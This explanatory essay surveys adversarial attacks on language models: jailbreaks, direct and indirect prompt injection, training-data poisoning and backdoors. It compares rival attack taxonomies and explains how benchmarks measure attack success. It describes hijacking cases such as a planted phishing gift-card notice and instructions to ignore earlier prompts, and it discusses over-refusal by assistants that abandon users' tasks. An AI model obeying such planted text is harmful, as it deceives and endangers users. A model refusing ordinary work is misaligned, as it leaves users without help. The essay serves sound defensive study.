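# Kinds of adversarial risk to language models, and the defences suited to each

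## How language models are attacked and where defences act

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and produces likely next words. Repeating this step yields chat answers, summaries, translations and computer code. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make the model behave in a way that its developer, the business running it or the person using it did not intend. Some attackers want content that the model would normally refuse to write, some want it to follow their instructions instead of its proper user's, and others want its answers to be bad. Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment*, call these the ethical, semantic and functional axes of failure. Defences range from filtering text before it reaches the model to changing the numbers the model computes, and which of them can stop a given attack depends largely on where the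 attack acts.

### From text to answer

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in many models. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

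The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms the vectors. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out a typical order of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of internet text, and it acquires harmful abilities along with useful ones. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of good example answers. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the main model towards answers that score well. Safety training uses the same methods to teach refusal,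 with examples that pair harmful requests with polite refusals. Because refusal is learned in this way, the model may well keep its earlier ability to write the forbidden text, which is why attackers try to bring that ability back.

An application built on a model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. The model receives the system prompt, the user's message and any attached documents as one sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security weaknesses to this sharing of one channel by data and instructions. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text supplied as data runs as a database command.

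### Kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. According to Vassilev and colleagues, hand-written jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses in particular. Safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pre-training, so a model may understand a request in a less common language without having learned to refuse it. Training also rewards the model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful ones, and a jailbreak can make these two aims conflict. Other jailbreaks come from automated search, in which an algorithm adjusts a string of tokens until the model begins to comply. The result often looks like gibberish. Attackers also use a second language model to rewrite requests, which tends to produce fluent text that a filter for strange text is unlikely to catch.

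Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model or application treats as instructions. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), an early study of the model GPT-3, examined two forms: goal hijacking, which replaces the intended task with the attacker's, and prompt leaking, which exposes the hidden instructions. The attacker may type the text directly or, in indirect prompt injection, place it in a web page, email or document that the model will process later. The victim of indirect injection is often the user.

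Papers differ on how "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" relate. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes them by what goes wrong. A jailbreak violates a safety policy, while an injection turns the attacker's content into instructions, sometimes with a jailbreak as its goal. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) counts the jailbreak as a form of prompt injection. A figure for "prompt injection" may therefore cover different failures in different papers.

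Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants examples in the training data to change how the model later behaves. Pre-training data comes from so many websites that nobody can check it all by hand, and later stages of training may also draw on many outside contributors. A common design is the backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a chosen word or phrase appears, so ordinary tests are likely to miss it. The trigger might switch off refusal, spoil summaries, or make a coding assistant suggest insecure code. Poisoning can serve any of the aims above.

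Some attacks only make the answers worse. Text hidden in a source can lead an assistant to summarise that source wrongly, leave out another one, work on a pointless side task or return nothing. Vassilev and colleagues divide such cases into attacks on integrity, where the output is wrong, and attacks on availability, where the output does not arrive in usable form. Neither kind has to involve a breach of content policy.

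### What the attacker has

The same taxonomy sorts attackers by what they control.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Attacks it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send text to the model and read the answers | Jailbreaks, direct prompt injection, extraction of the system prompt |
| A resource | Edit a document, web page or email that the model will process | Indirect prompt injection, including injection that degrades answers |
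| Training data | Insert or alter a share of the examples | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| The model | Change the weights, through a fine-tuning service or an openly released copy | Removal of refusal by further training; release of a poisoned model |

What an attacker knows about a system is separate from what they can control. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including its weights, while a black-box attacker sees little beyond its answers. An attack string found by white-box search on an openly released model sometimes works on a closed one, which narrows the gap between the two. Some services also return token probabilities or let users adjust how the model samples, and both help an attacker who has only query access.

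An attacker who has a model's weights can run it on their own machine without any of the filters or restrictions in the surrounding software. The only remaining defence is the behaviour trained into the weights, and the attacker can train the model further to remove that too.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a system prompt tells a model to correct the grammar of any document the user supplies and return only the corrected text. A user uploads a supplier's report, to which someone at the supplier has added a sentence asking the model to do something else. The model should correct that sentence if it needs correcting and return it with the rest of the report.

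**Input filter.** Before the model runs, the application can inspect the document. It might compute perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model, or pass the document to a guard model, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It can also alter the input by paraphrasing it or by adding markers around it to show that it comes from an untrusted source. The task limits which of these methods are suitable, since paraphrasing would remove the errors the user wants corrected, and a filter that deletes instructions would ruin an instruction manual.

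Developers build defences into the model weights during training, before the request arrives. They can include attacks among the training examples, or train the model to rank instructions by source, so that the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks an attached document. Nothing at this stage examines the supplier's report in particular, and the model's response to it depends on that earlier training.

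**Activations during generation.** While the model processes the report, a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) can look for a pattern that goes with following a planted instruction. Other methods change the activations. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes one called steering. In outline, developers record activations on safe and unsafe prompts, derive a direction from the contrast, and add a scaled copy of it at chosen layers as the model writes. Software can also use the direction for detection, by measuring how closely the current activations align with it. *SoK* (2025), a systematisation of research on guardrails, also places methods that examine gradients at this stage. Gradients show how a small change in each weight would affect a chosen score. A defence can also act one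 step later, on the logits, by raising the scores of tokens that begin a refusal. Pushing the grammar assistant towards refusal would be the wrong remedy, however, because the user's request is legitimate.

**Output filter.** A guard model can check the finished answer, alone or together with the request, and the application can then block the answer or have another model revise it. Software can catch a leaked system prompt by comparing runs of words in the answer with the prompt. A filter for forbidden content may well pass a hijacked answer, because the planted task could be harmless. Checking whether the answer still resembles the input document is cruder but would probably be more useful here.

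**Permissions of the application.** The last defence is to limit what the application lets the model's answer do. If the application only displays text, the planted sentence can at worst mislead the user or spoil a document. If the assistant can also send email or open web addresses, the sentence might make it send the user's files to the attacker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang hold that untrusted language should never directly authorise an external action. Their controls include narrow permissions for each tool, fixed formats for tool calls and human approval for anything irreversible. These controls do not rely on the model's judgement, which fits the advice of Vassilev and colleagues to design systems assuming that the model can and will produce malicious output.

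Where defences are useful depends on the attacker. If the user is the attacker and disguises a request for forbidden content as a document to correct, limiting the model's permissions doesn't help, because the harm lies in the text, but an output filter can check for the forbidden content. If the supplier's added text only makes the model introduce errors, a content filter finds nothing in the input or the output. Resemblance to the original is also weak evidence of a good correction, since a bad correction resembles the original too.

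Luo and Han divide the route more finely, into six stages: training, input guard, input modification, inference, output refinement and output guard. They put blocking a text and rewriting it in separate stages. They have no stage for permissions, which matter less for the attacks they study, jailbreaks that a user types directly.

### Surface and internal defences

A surface defence inspects or alters only the text going into or out of the model, while an internal defence reads or changes the model's activations. In the grammar assistant, the input and output filters are surface defences, and the probe and the steering vector are internal ones. Permissions are neither, since they limit only the effects an answer can have.

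Even a sophisticated surface defence, such as a guard model with its own layers and activations, handles only the text going into or out of the model it protects. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, bases its software on this common feature, noting that mainstream defences, however complex, "ultimately transform text inputs or outputs".

Preference training is the awkward case. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used form of it, each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. For safety training the preferred answer might be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful reply. Training lowers the loss

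$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ gives the probabilities that the model in training assigns to each answer, $\pi_0$ those of a frozen earlier copy, $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more strongly than the frozen copy did. Only the probabilities of output text enter the formula. The updates nevertheless change the weights, and the activations change with them, but the loss sets no target for what those activations should look like. A training method whose loss contains a term for the activations themselves is plainly internal.

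Researchers disagree about whether DPO and related methods are surface-level or internal defences. Khanna and colleagues call DPO surface-level because it enforces a preference between outputs. *DecipherGuard* (2025) classes everything built in by training or fine-tuning as internal and runtime guardrails as external, and *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) also classes RLHF as internal. The claim that "surface defences are not enough" is about filters if the term covers only text, but it is much broader if the term includes preference training, which produces much of a model's refusal behaviour. Preference training is therefore best treated as a separate, borderline case, since it is neither a text filter nor a defence aimed at activations.

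### Terms for success and cost

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts judged to have succeeded. Some papers count goals instead of attempts, and Luo and Han give formulas for both. If one attempt in ten at a single goal works, the rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by goals. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector wrongly flags. Over-refusal is the refusal or blocking of a harmless request, whether because of a filter or the model's own training. An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence under test. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "adaptive" more loosely, for an adversary who sends many queries and learns from the answers. Such an attack need not take the defence into account.

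## The division into ethical, semantic and functional risks, and its rivals

Khanna and colleagues link their three axes of failure to a benchmark called ALKALI, a fixed set of 9,000 prompts that other researchers can run on their own models. They gathered the prompts from earlier papers on attacks. Each prompt belongs to one of three classes, and each class has two subtypes. The composition in the paper's second version (a third has since appeared) is as follows.

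| Class | Axis of failure | Subtype | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Ethical | Optimisation-based | 1,200 |
| Jailbreak | Ethical | Long-tail distribution | 1,500 |
| Control generation | Semantic | Direct attacks | 1,600 |
| Control generation | Semantic | Indirect attacks | 1,400 |
| Performance degradation | Functional | Dataset poisoning | 1,800 |
| Performance degradation | Functional | Prompt injection | 1,500 |

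The classes are of similar size: 2,700 jailbreaks, 3,000 control attacks and 3,300 attacks on performance.

### What the classes contain

Attackers produce optimisation-based jailbreaks by automated search, often for a suffix to add to the request, or by having a second language model rewrite the request. Khanna and colleagues also include in this category methods that change the settings for how the model picks its tokens or that manipulate its internal representations. Long-tail attacks rely on rare or unusual inputs, such as elaborate persuasion or words drawn as pictures out of keyboard characters. The paper also sorts jailbreaks by intent into three groups: harm to society, violation of privacy, and disinformation or deception.

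Control generation covers direct and indirect prompt injection in the usual sense. Its two intents are prompt leaking and goal hijacking, and the paper formally defines goal hijacking. A system prompt $S$ gives the model a goal $G$. A malicious input $P$ hijacks the model if it causes the model to pursue a different goal $G'$ by following the instructions in $P$ instead of those in $S$. The definition does not require the result to be harmful.

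Attacks on performance aim to reduce a model's accuracy, reliability or consistency. "Prompt injection" here means a crafted prompt that leads to incorrect or contradictory answers, a narrower sense than usual. The attacker intends to cause wrong classification, answer disparity (identical prompts receive conflicting answers) or consistency violation (the model contradicts its earlier answers or established facts).

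The classes are named after attacks and the axes after failures, which are worth defining separately. Ethical risk is the risk that the model produces content its policy forbids. Semantic risk is the risk that it follows an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's, or reveals its hidden instructions. Functional risk is the risk that its answers become wrong, inconsistent or useless, which can happen without breaching policy.

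### What "orthogonal" could mean

In an appendix, Khanna and colleagues conclude that adversarial risk appears along "orthogonal dimensions—ethical, semantic, and functional" and that surface-level defences alone cannot address it. They do not define "orthogonal" there. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the word in a geometric sense to describe the changes that safety training makes to a model's weights. They also use it loosely, writing that alignment and robustness are orthogonal because alignment concerns behaviour with cooperative prompts and robustness concerns behaviour under attack. Applied to the three risks, the word could mean at least three things, each of which requires different evidence.

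"Orthogonal" could mean that the classes are exclusive, so that no attack belongs to two of them. The composition of ALKALI suggests this, since the subtype counts add up to exactly 9,000, so each prompt has one place. But this would be an odd use of the geometrical term, because a point has a position on every perpendicular axis, as a town has both a latitude and a longitude. If the risks are dimensions in that sense, an attack should have a value on all three.

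It could also mean that failure rates vary independently. Let $r_E$ and $r_S$ be a model's failure rates under ethical and semantic attacks. Across a large group of models, independence would imply

$$\mathrm{corr}(r_E, r_S) \approx 0$$

and the same for the other two pairs. A company choosing a model could then learn nothing about its resistance to hijacking from its resistance to jailbreaks.

The claim could also be about activations. Suppose researchers find a direction $v_E$ along which the activations for ethical attacks differ from those for harmless inputs, and a direction $v_S$ that does the same for hijacking. The model would represent the two orthogonally if these directions were at a right angle, so that $v_E \cdot v_S = 0$. AVQI, the vulnerability index that Khanna and colleagues compute from activations, cannot settle this because it groups answers into safe, unsafe and jailbreak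 rather than by the three risks.

Exclusive classes and independent failures can conflict. Suppose that 20% of attempts against a model yield forbidden content and 30% yield a hijack. About 6% of attempts should yield both if the two outcomes are independent, but none should if they are exclusive. Exclusivity is a strong form of dependence, because forbidden content would rule out a hijack. The rates of the two outcomes could still be uncorrelated across models in either case.

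More importantly, none of these readings supports the conclusion about surface defences. If the classes are exclusive, a defender may need a separate measure for each, but each could be a text filter. Much the same is true if their failure rates are independent. Separate directions in the activations would make internal detection easier, but would not show that detection from text fails. The case against surface defences therefore needs evidence about those defences. Khanna and colleagues offer some when they argue that successful attacks resemble safe text inside the model. Their defence, GRACE, also fits poorly with the idea of separate dimensions, because one term in its training loss pulls unsafe and jailbreak answers into a single region.

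### Whether an attack can belong to two classes

The sources of the prompts give reason to doubt that the classes are exclusive. For both long-tail jailbreaks and direct control attacks, the second version cites Jiang, Chen and Tang's *Prompt Packer* (2023), on harmful instructions hidden inside compound ones, and the report by Schulhoff and colleagues (2023) on the HackAPrompt competition. These two subtypes make up 3,100 of the 9,000 prompts. Prompts from one source may differ in kind, and careful sorting could have separated them. But the appendix only describes the classes and gives no rule for borderline prompts, although its outline lists boundary criteria.

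The taxonomy puts adversarial suffixes in two classes. The overview lists malicious suffixes among direct control attacks, but the appendix treats the best-known way of finding them, a gradient-based search by Zou and colleagues (2023), as an optimisation-based jailbreak. Similarly, persuasion belongs to the long-tail subtype, yet one of the three sources for the optimisation-based subtype is a paper on persuasion by Ke and colleagues (2025).

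Prompt injection is even harder to classify. An attack whose text reaches the model through retrieved content counts as control generation, but a subtype named "prompt injection" is listed under performance degradation. Both draw on *Not What You've Signed Up For* by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), an early demonstration of indirect prompt injection against real applications. It is one of three sources for indirect control attacks and the only source for the functional class. The paper is about text that reaches a model during use, so it is an unlikely source of 1,800 examples of poisoned training data.

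A more basic problem is that those 1,800 prompts cannot poison a model, because poisoning changes a model while it trains. Khanna and colleagues send the full set of prompts to 21 finished models, including closed ones such as GPT-4, whose training they do not control. The prompts might contain misleading examples for the model to imitate within the conversation, which would be reasonable to test but would not be dataset poisoning.

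The second version of the paper lacks complete worked examples of wrong classification and answer disparity, which would help to show what a functional attack is. It still has placeholder text where the original prompt, the normal answer and the attacked answer should be. The definition of wrong classification also widens the overlap between categories, because it may include racial bias, gender bias and the spread of misinformation, and the paper's list of jailbreak intents includes stereotypes and disinformation.

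The examples the paper does give tend to cross the boundaries between categories. Khanna and colleagues illustrate goal hijacking with a system prompt for correcting grammar and an input that tells the model to declare that it hates humans, which it does. The model has followed the wrong instructions, failed to correct any grammar, and produced a hateful sentence that many content policies forbid. Several of the sample jailbreaks also involve goal hijacking, because they obtain forbidden content by first telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions.

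The formal definition of hijacking makes overlap between the categories hard to avoid. If a system prompt forbids harmful content, a jailbreak that uses its own instructions to defeat that rule also replaces $G$ with some $G'$. And when a hijack prevents the model from pursuing $G$, whoever wanted $G$ gets a useless answer.

One could defend the taxonomy by classifying each attack according to the attacker's main aim. Someone who overrides a model's instructions to obtain forbidden content mainly wants the content, so this rule would settle the example jailbreaks. It doesn't cover attacks with joint aims, though, and a prompt or server log seldom shows what the attacker wanted. The same planted instruction to recommend one brand of kettle could come from a seller who wants sales or a prankster who wants the assistant to look foolish. The rule would also leave few attacks in the semantic class,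 because few attackers hijack a model for its own sake, apart from those who want to read a hidden system prompt.

The three risks are nevertheless distinct, because each can occur without the others. An ethical failure can occur alone when a user obtains forbidden content from a model with no system prompt by asking in a language that its safety training covered poorly. A semantic failure can occur alone when a user talks a shop's assistant into writing a poem, which breaks the shop's instructions but harms nobody. A functional failure can occur alone when poisoned training data leads a coding assistant to suggest insecure code, although no one has asked for anything forbidden and no rival instruction is present.

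It is therefore better to treat the three risks as labels that can apply to the same attack than as mutually exclusive classes. A successful attack has at least one label, so there are seven possible combinations, and ALKALI has a class for three of them. The claim that the risks are "orthogonal" is false if it means that no attack belongs to two classes. The weaker claim that the three kinds of failure are conceptually distinct still holds.

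### Other meanings of "semantic"

Of the three axis names, "semantic" is the most likely to mislead, because Khanna and colleagues use the word in connection with all three classes. They apply it to hijacking, reasoning that control attacks subvert what the model's generation is meant to do. They also use "semantic drift" for an effect of poisoned data, which is a functional risk, and "unsafe semantics" for the harmful meaning of a jailbreak, which is an ethical one.

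Other researchers use "semantic" to describe the way an attack is written. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, call rephrasing a malicious request while keeping its intent "semantic rewriting", and class it as a form of obfuscation. Some papers call any attack in ordinary, fluent language semantic, to distinguish it from gibberish. A detector that catches rephrased harmful requests may well count as a defence against semantic attacks in this sense, but its success would be little evidence that it also stops hijacking.

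A linguist might call semantic risks "pragmatic" instead. Semantics is the study of what sentences mean, and pragmatics is the study of how people use them in context. A command planted in a web page means the same as it would in a system prompt, but the model makes a mistake about who is giving the command and whether that person is entitled to. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) groups instruction conflict, embedded commands and policy ambiguity under pragmatics, so a reader who searches for work on semantic risk could easily miss this benchmark on the same subject.

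### Dividing attacks by objective

Security researchers more often classify attacks by what the attacker wants. Wang, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives*, distinguish four objectives: privacy, integrity, availability and misuse. Privacy attacks extract sensitive or proprietary details, such as training data, personal information or the model's parameters, and misuse attacks obtain harmful or misleading content. Vassilev and colleagues use the same four categories for attacks on generative models.

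These classes only partly match the ethical, semantic and functional axes. Misuse is close to ethical risk, and integrity and availability together roughly cover functional risk, but privacy has no class of its own in ALKALI. Khanna and colleagues place the theft of personal information under jailbreaks and the theft of the system prompt under control generation, whereas Wang and colleagues put both under privacy. Wang and colleagues also include attacks for which ALKALI has no subtype, such as membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, and model extraction, in which the attacker uses the answers to many queries to build a copy of the model.

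Semantic risk has no counterpart among the four objectives. Wang and colleagues treat indirect prompt injection as a technique and file it under three of the four. Their examples come from Greshake and colleagues' work on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. Planted text led the assistant to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, which is a failure of integrity. Other planted text could make the model repeat a task in a loop before it answered, so that it timed out and became unavailable. Planted text could also make it direct users to phishing sites or malware, which Wang and colleagues count as misuse. In all three cases the attacker uses the same route, and the model follows instructions that it should have treated as data.

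Backdoors are similarly spread across privacy, integrity and availability. The availability case shows why classifying an attack by its objective can be more informative than classifying it by its technique. An attacker plants passages in the documents an assistant searches. When the assistant retrieves one of these passages for a user's question, it triggers the model's safety training and the model refuses to answer. A defender wants the model to refuse a jailbreak, but here refusal is the attacker's goal. Making the model more likely to refuse would lower ethical risk but could make this attack easier.

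Wang and colleagues argue that their scheme fits the aims of security work because it identifies what practitioners have to protect. This is largely convincing for the top level. Below that, the scheme changes its principle of division, since the seven headings under integrity include data poisoning, weight poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples, which are all methods. "Misuse" is also a strange name for the phishing case, since the person using the assistant is the victim. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues describe attacks by several attributes at once, giving each an objective, a vulnerable component (data, prompts, weights or gradients), a type of attack and a technique. A jailbreak, for example, might be described as misuse carried out through the prompt by prompt injection. This is less tidy than a tree with four branches but more accurate, because one technique can serve several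 objectives.

### Dividing attacks by technique, stage or cause

Giarrusso and colleagues object to taxonomies based on risk for a different reason. In an attack spread over several turns, the harmful purpose may become explicit only near the end. Labelling the kind of harm then does little to help recognise the earlier messages, which look harmless but steer the conversation step by step. They propose classifying jailbreaks into seven families by how the text works on the model.

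Impersonation and fictional scenarios give the model a role or a story in which its usual limits seem not to apply. Privilege escalation claims special authority, such as an administrator's. Persuasion appeals to logic, expertise, emotion or urgency. Cognitive overload distracts the model from the harmful part with long or complicated material, and obfuscation disguises the wording. The remaining families are goal conflict and data poisoning. Because the taxonomy covers only attacks made through prompts, "data poisoning" presumably doesn't mean planting examples in a training set.

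The scheme rests partly on an experiment in which Giarrusso and colleagues asked 48 Master's students at Sapienza University of Rome to attack Minerva-7B-instruct, a small model for Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. The researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand. Most were in Italian, and they averaged 2.95 adversarial prompts each. Five of the nine tasks concerned ethical risk as defined above: eliciting gender bias, ethnic bias, private information, instructions for physical harm and instructions for non-physical harm. Three concerned semantic risk: breaking arbitrary rules in the system prompt, discovering a hidden word and extracting parts of the prompt. The remaining task was to make the model hallucinate, that is, state falsehoods as fact, which is a functional failure.

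The same set of technique labels worked for all nine tasks. This is fairly good evidence that an attack's technique and the failure it causes are separate attributes, and that a list of one cannot replace a list of the other. The experiment is weaker evidence about which techniques matter most, because it tested one small model and the attackers were all students on the same course. An attack can also belong to more than one family, and Giarrusso and colleagues designed the labelling to record combinations. Role play in particular often accompanies other techniques.

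Another approach classifies attacks by when and where they enter. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang organise their survey by the stages of a model's life and the layers of the application around it. Wang and colleagues list an earlier survey that also follows the model's life cycle, and another that sorts attacks by the level of the computer system they strike, from hardware and operating system up to the user. Vassilev and colleagues do something similar when they divide attackers by access.

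The oldest rival division sorts jailbreaks by cause. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses of safety training. They called its narrow coverage "mismatched generalisation" and the conflict between obeying and refusing "competing objectives". They attacked GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, so their success rates are now of historical interest, but later taxonomies still use the distinction. Giarrusso and colleagues connect their obfuscation family to mismatched generalisation, and Wang and colleagues use both causes as headings for jailbreaks.

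Wang and colleagues also place prompts that tell the model to ignore its system prompt under competing objectives. They say these are also prompt injection, except that the user is the attacker. This is another case of the overlap between jailbreaks and control attacks in ALKALI. Neither cause explains much outside safety training. If a planted sentence makes a model summarise a page wrongly, the model may have had nothing to refuse. The more natural explanation is that it receives instructions and data through the same channel.

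### One web page under each scheme

Another attack on Bing Chat is a useful test case. A user asks the search assistant a question, and one of the web pages it reads contains text from an attacker. The text causes the assistant to tell the user that they have won a gift card and should verify their account through a link, which leads to a phishing site that collects their password. Such a page is often called "poisoned", although nobody has tampered with the model's training data.

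| Scheme | Divides attacks by | Class of this attack | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna and colleagues | A mixture of method and failure | Control generation, indirect (semantic) | The name "prompt injection" points to performance degradation, and the intent to deceive points to jailbreaks |
| Wang and colleagues | Objective | Misuse, as fraud | A false summary would be an attack on integrity, and a stalled answer one on availability |
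| Vassilev and colleagues | Objective, and what the attacker controls | Most naturally integrity, by an attacker who controls a resource | Copying the user's conversation to the attacker would make it an attack on privacy |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Technique | Undetermined without the wording; privilege escalation if the text poses as an administrator's order | Different wording with the same effect |
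| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | Stage of life and layer of the application | Prompt injection during use, through retrieved content | Collection of the page for a training set would make it data poisoning |
| Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt | Cause in training | Competing objectives, loosely | Text in an unusual encoding would add mismatched generalisation |

The attack falls under more than one of the three risks defined above. The assistant obeyed the page instead of the user, which is a semantic failure. The user's question probably went unanswered, which is a functional failure. There is also an ethical failure if the policy forbids helping with fraud, as most policies presumably do.

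Few of the schemes have mutually exclusive classes. An attack can combine several techniques or serve two objectives, as when a phishing message both deceives a user and obtains private data. Classifying attacks by point of entry comes closest, because a piece of hostile text usually reaches the model by one route at a time. Even so, a company might collect a web page for training while its assistant retrieves the same page for a user, and the page would enter at two stages.

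Classifying attacks by point of entry also has the best claim to completeness, since every attack has to reach the system somewhere. The four objectives are nearly as broad. Any list of techniques will fall behind as people invent new ones, and the seven families leave out everything that doesn't happen through a prompt. Khanna and colleagues describe ALKALI as the most comprehensive adversarial benchmark to date, but its three classes have no obvious place for membership inference, model extraction or "sponge" inputs, which Wang and colleagues describe as inputs built to make a model consume as much time and energy as possible.

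A defender needs different schemes for different decisions. For the phishing page, the point of entry helps the defender decide where to act. The application could mark retrieved text as untrusted, or show no links that come only from such text. Screening the user's own messages would achieve nothing, because the attack comes from a web page that the attacker controls. The objective helps the defender decide what to limit, in this case the user's exposure to unknown sites. A technique label is more useful for collecting examples to train a detector. Giarrusso and colleagues use theirs for detection, giving GPT-5 the taxonomy to help it recognise jailbreaks. The cause matters most to the developer, who can widen the safety training or teach the model which sources to obey.

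The ethical, semantic and functional labels are more useful for deciding whether an attack has succeeded than for choosing where to place a defence. Semantic failures can start with the user or with a web page, and functional failures can start in training or during use. A tester who checks the assistant's answer only for forbidden content might well pass a polite notice about a gift card. To detect the hijack, the tester has to know what the user asked for and which instructions came from the page. To detect the functional failure, the tester also has to know what a good answer to the question would have been.

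## How each kind of failure is measured

An attack success rate means little unless the tester defines success, and the definition differs for each of the three risks. A content policy may be enough to score a jailbreak, but scoring a loss of accuracy requires the correct answers and the model's accuracy without the attack.

### Forbidden content

Early automated tests checked answers for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack. This takes little compute, but it misses cases where the model apologises and then gives the forbidden answer, and it counts useless answers as successes if they contain no apology.

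Two benchmarks from 2024 improved on this. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, gave researchers a shared list of harmful behaviours and a shared procedure. An attack method writes prompts for each behaviour, the model answers, and a classifier decides whether the answer displays the behaviour. StrongREJECT, by Alexandra Souly and others, dealt with what its title calls "empty jailbreaks", where the model complies but gives the attacker nothing of value. A judge model grades each answer on three points, which combine as

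$$\text{score} = (1 - R)\cdot\frac{S + C}{2}$$

where $R$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $S$ and $C$ rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A vague answer rated 0.2 on both scores 0.2, whereas a search for refusal phrases would count it as a full success.

More recently, MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, introduced version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. The benchmark's main measure is the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety in normal use and its safety under attack. For text models, MLCommons sets the baseline with 1,200 prompts across twelve categories of hazard, asked as an ordinary user would ask them. Without this baseline, answers that the model would have given anyway could be attributed to the jailbreak.

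The gap needs to be read together with the baseline. If a model answers safely 95% of the time in normal use and 80% under attack, its gap is 15 percentage points. A model that scores 60% and 58% has a gap of only 2 points but is much less safe in both conditions. None of the 39 models that MLCommons tested did as well under attack as in normal use.

MLCommons notes, among other limitations, that the benchmark covers only English and single-turn conversations, and that its automated evaluator makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions. MLCommons also leaves the models' names out of the published results, so buyers can't use the results to choose between products. It calls version 0.5 a draft release and planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026.

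### Errors by the judge

A judge that is right most of the time can still give a misleading ASR, especially when few attacks succeed. Let $p$ be the true ASR, $s$ the share of real successes that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags as successes. The reported rate is then

$$r = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

Suppose the true attack success rate (ASR) is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. In 1,000 attempts there are 20 real successes, of which the judge catches 18. It also flags 49 of the 980 failures. That makes 67 flagged answers, so the reported ASR is 6.7%, more than three times the true figure. Nearly three quarters of the flagged answers are false alarms.

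The same judge underestimates high rates. When the true ASR is 60%, the measured ASR is 56%, because missed successes outnumber false alarms. The judge also makes good defences look weak. If a defence halves the true ASR from 2% to 1%, the measured ASR falls only from 6.7% to about 5.9%.

A tester who knows $s$ and $f$ can calculate $p = (r - f)/(s - f)$. People have to label a sample of answers by hand to estimate $s$ and $f$, and the estimates may not carry over from one model to another. A defence that changes the style of the answers could also change how often the judge is wrong, so the difference between results before and after the defence would partly reflect the change in the judge's error rate.

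Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, regard this as a serious obstacle to research on attacks. They cite studies in which language-model judges often did little better than random guessing. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since a judge's accuracy depends heavily on how hard the cases are. Their point about proprietary judges is harder to answer, because the company that runs such a model may change it, making results from different months no longer comparable.

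Schwinn and colleagues also argue that part of the problem is the question the judge is asked. The boundaries between a clear refusal, an answer that agrees to help but gets the facts wrong, and a harmful answer are unclear, and human raters disagree about them too. Developers also want different things from their models. HarmBench includes copyright among its harms, for example, but some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing existing text. Such a model may copy a passage for anyone who asks, so an overall score that includes copyright mixes a design choice with a weakness under attack. Schwinn and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to test one type of harm at a time.

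### Hijacked instructions

AgentDojo, a benchmark for hijacking that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, tests assistants that can use tools such as email or online banking. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, which is injected into the data the assistant reads while it works. The benchmark separately measures whether the assistant did the injected task and whether it still did the user's task. Code checks the results, for instance by looking at whether a certain email was sent. This avoids most judge error, but it only works for tasks that leave a checkable result.

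The second measure is needed because an assistant can resist every injection by doing nothing. Suppose one assistant carries out the injected task in 5 of 100 tests and the user's task in 80. Another stops work whenever it meets an instruction in a document, so it never does the injected task but finishes the user's task in only 30 tests. The second assistant has the lower ASR, but most users would probably find it useless, and an attacker who only wanted to disrupt their work would have succeeded in most of the tests.

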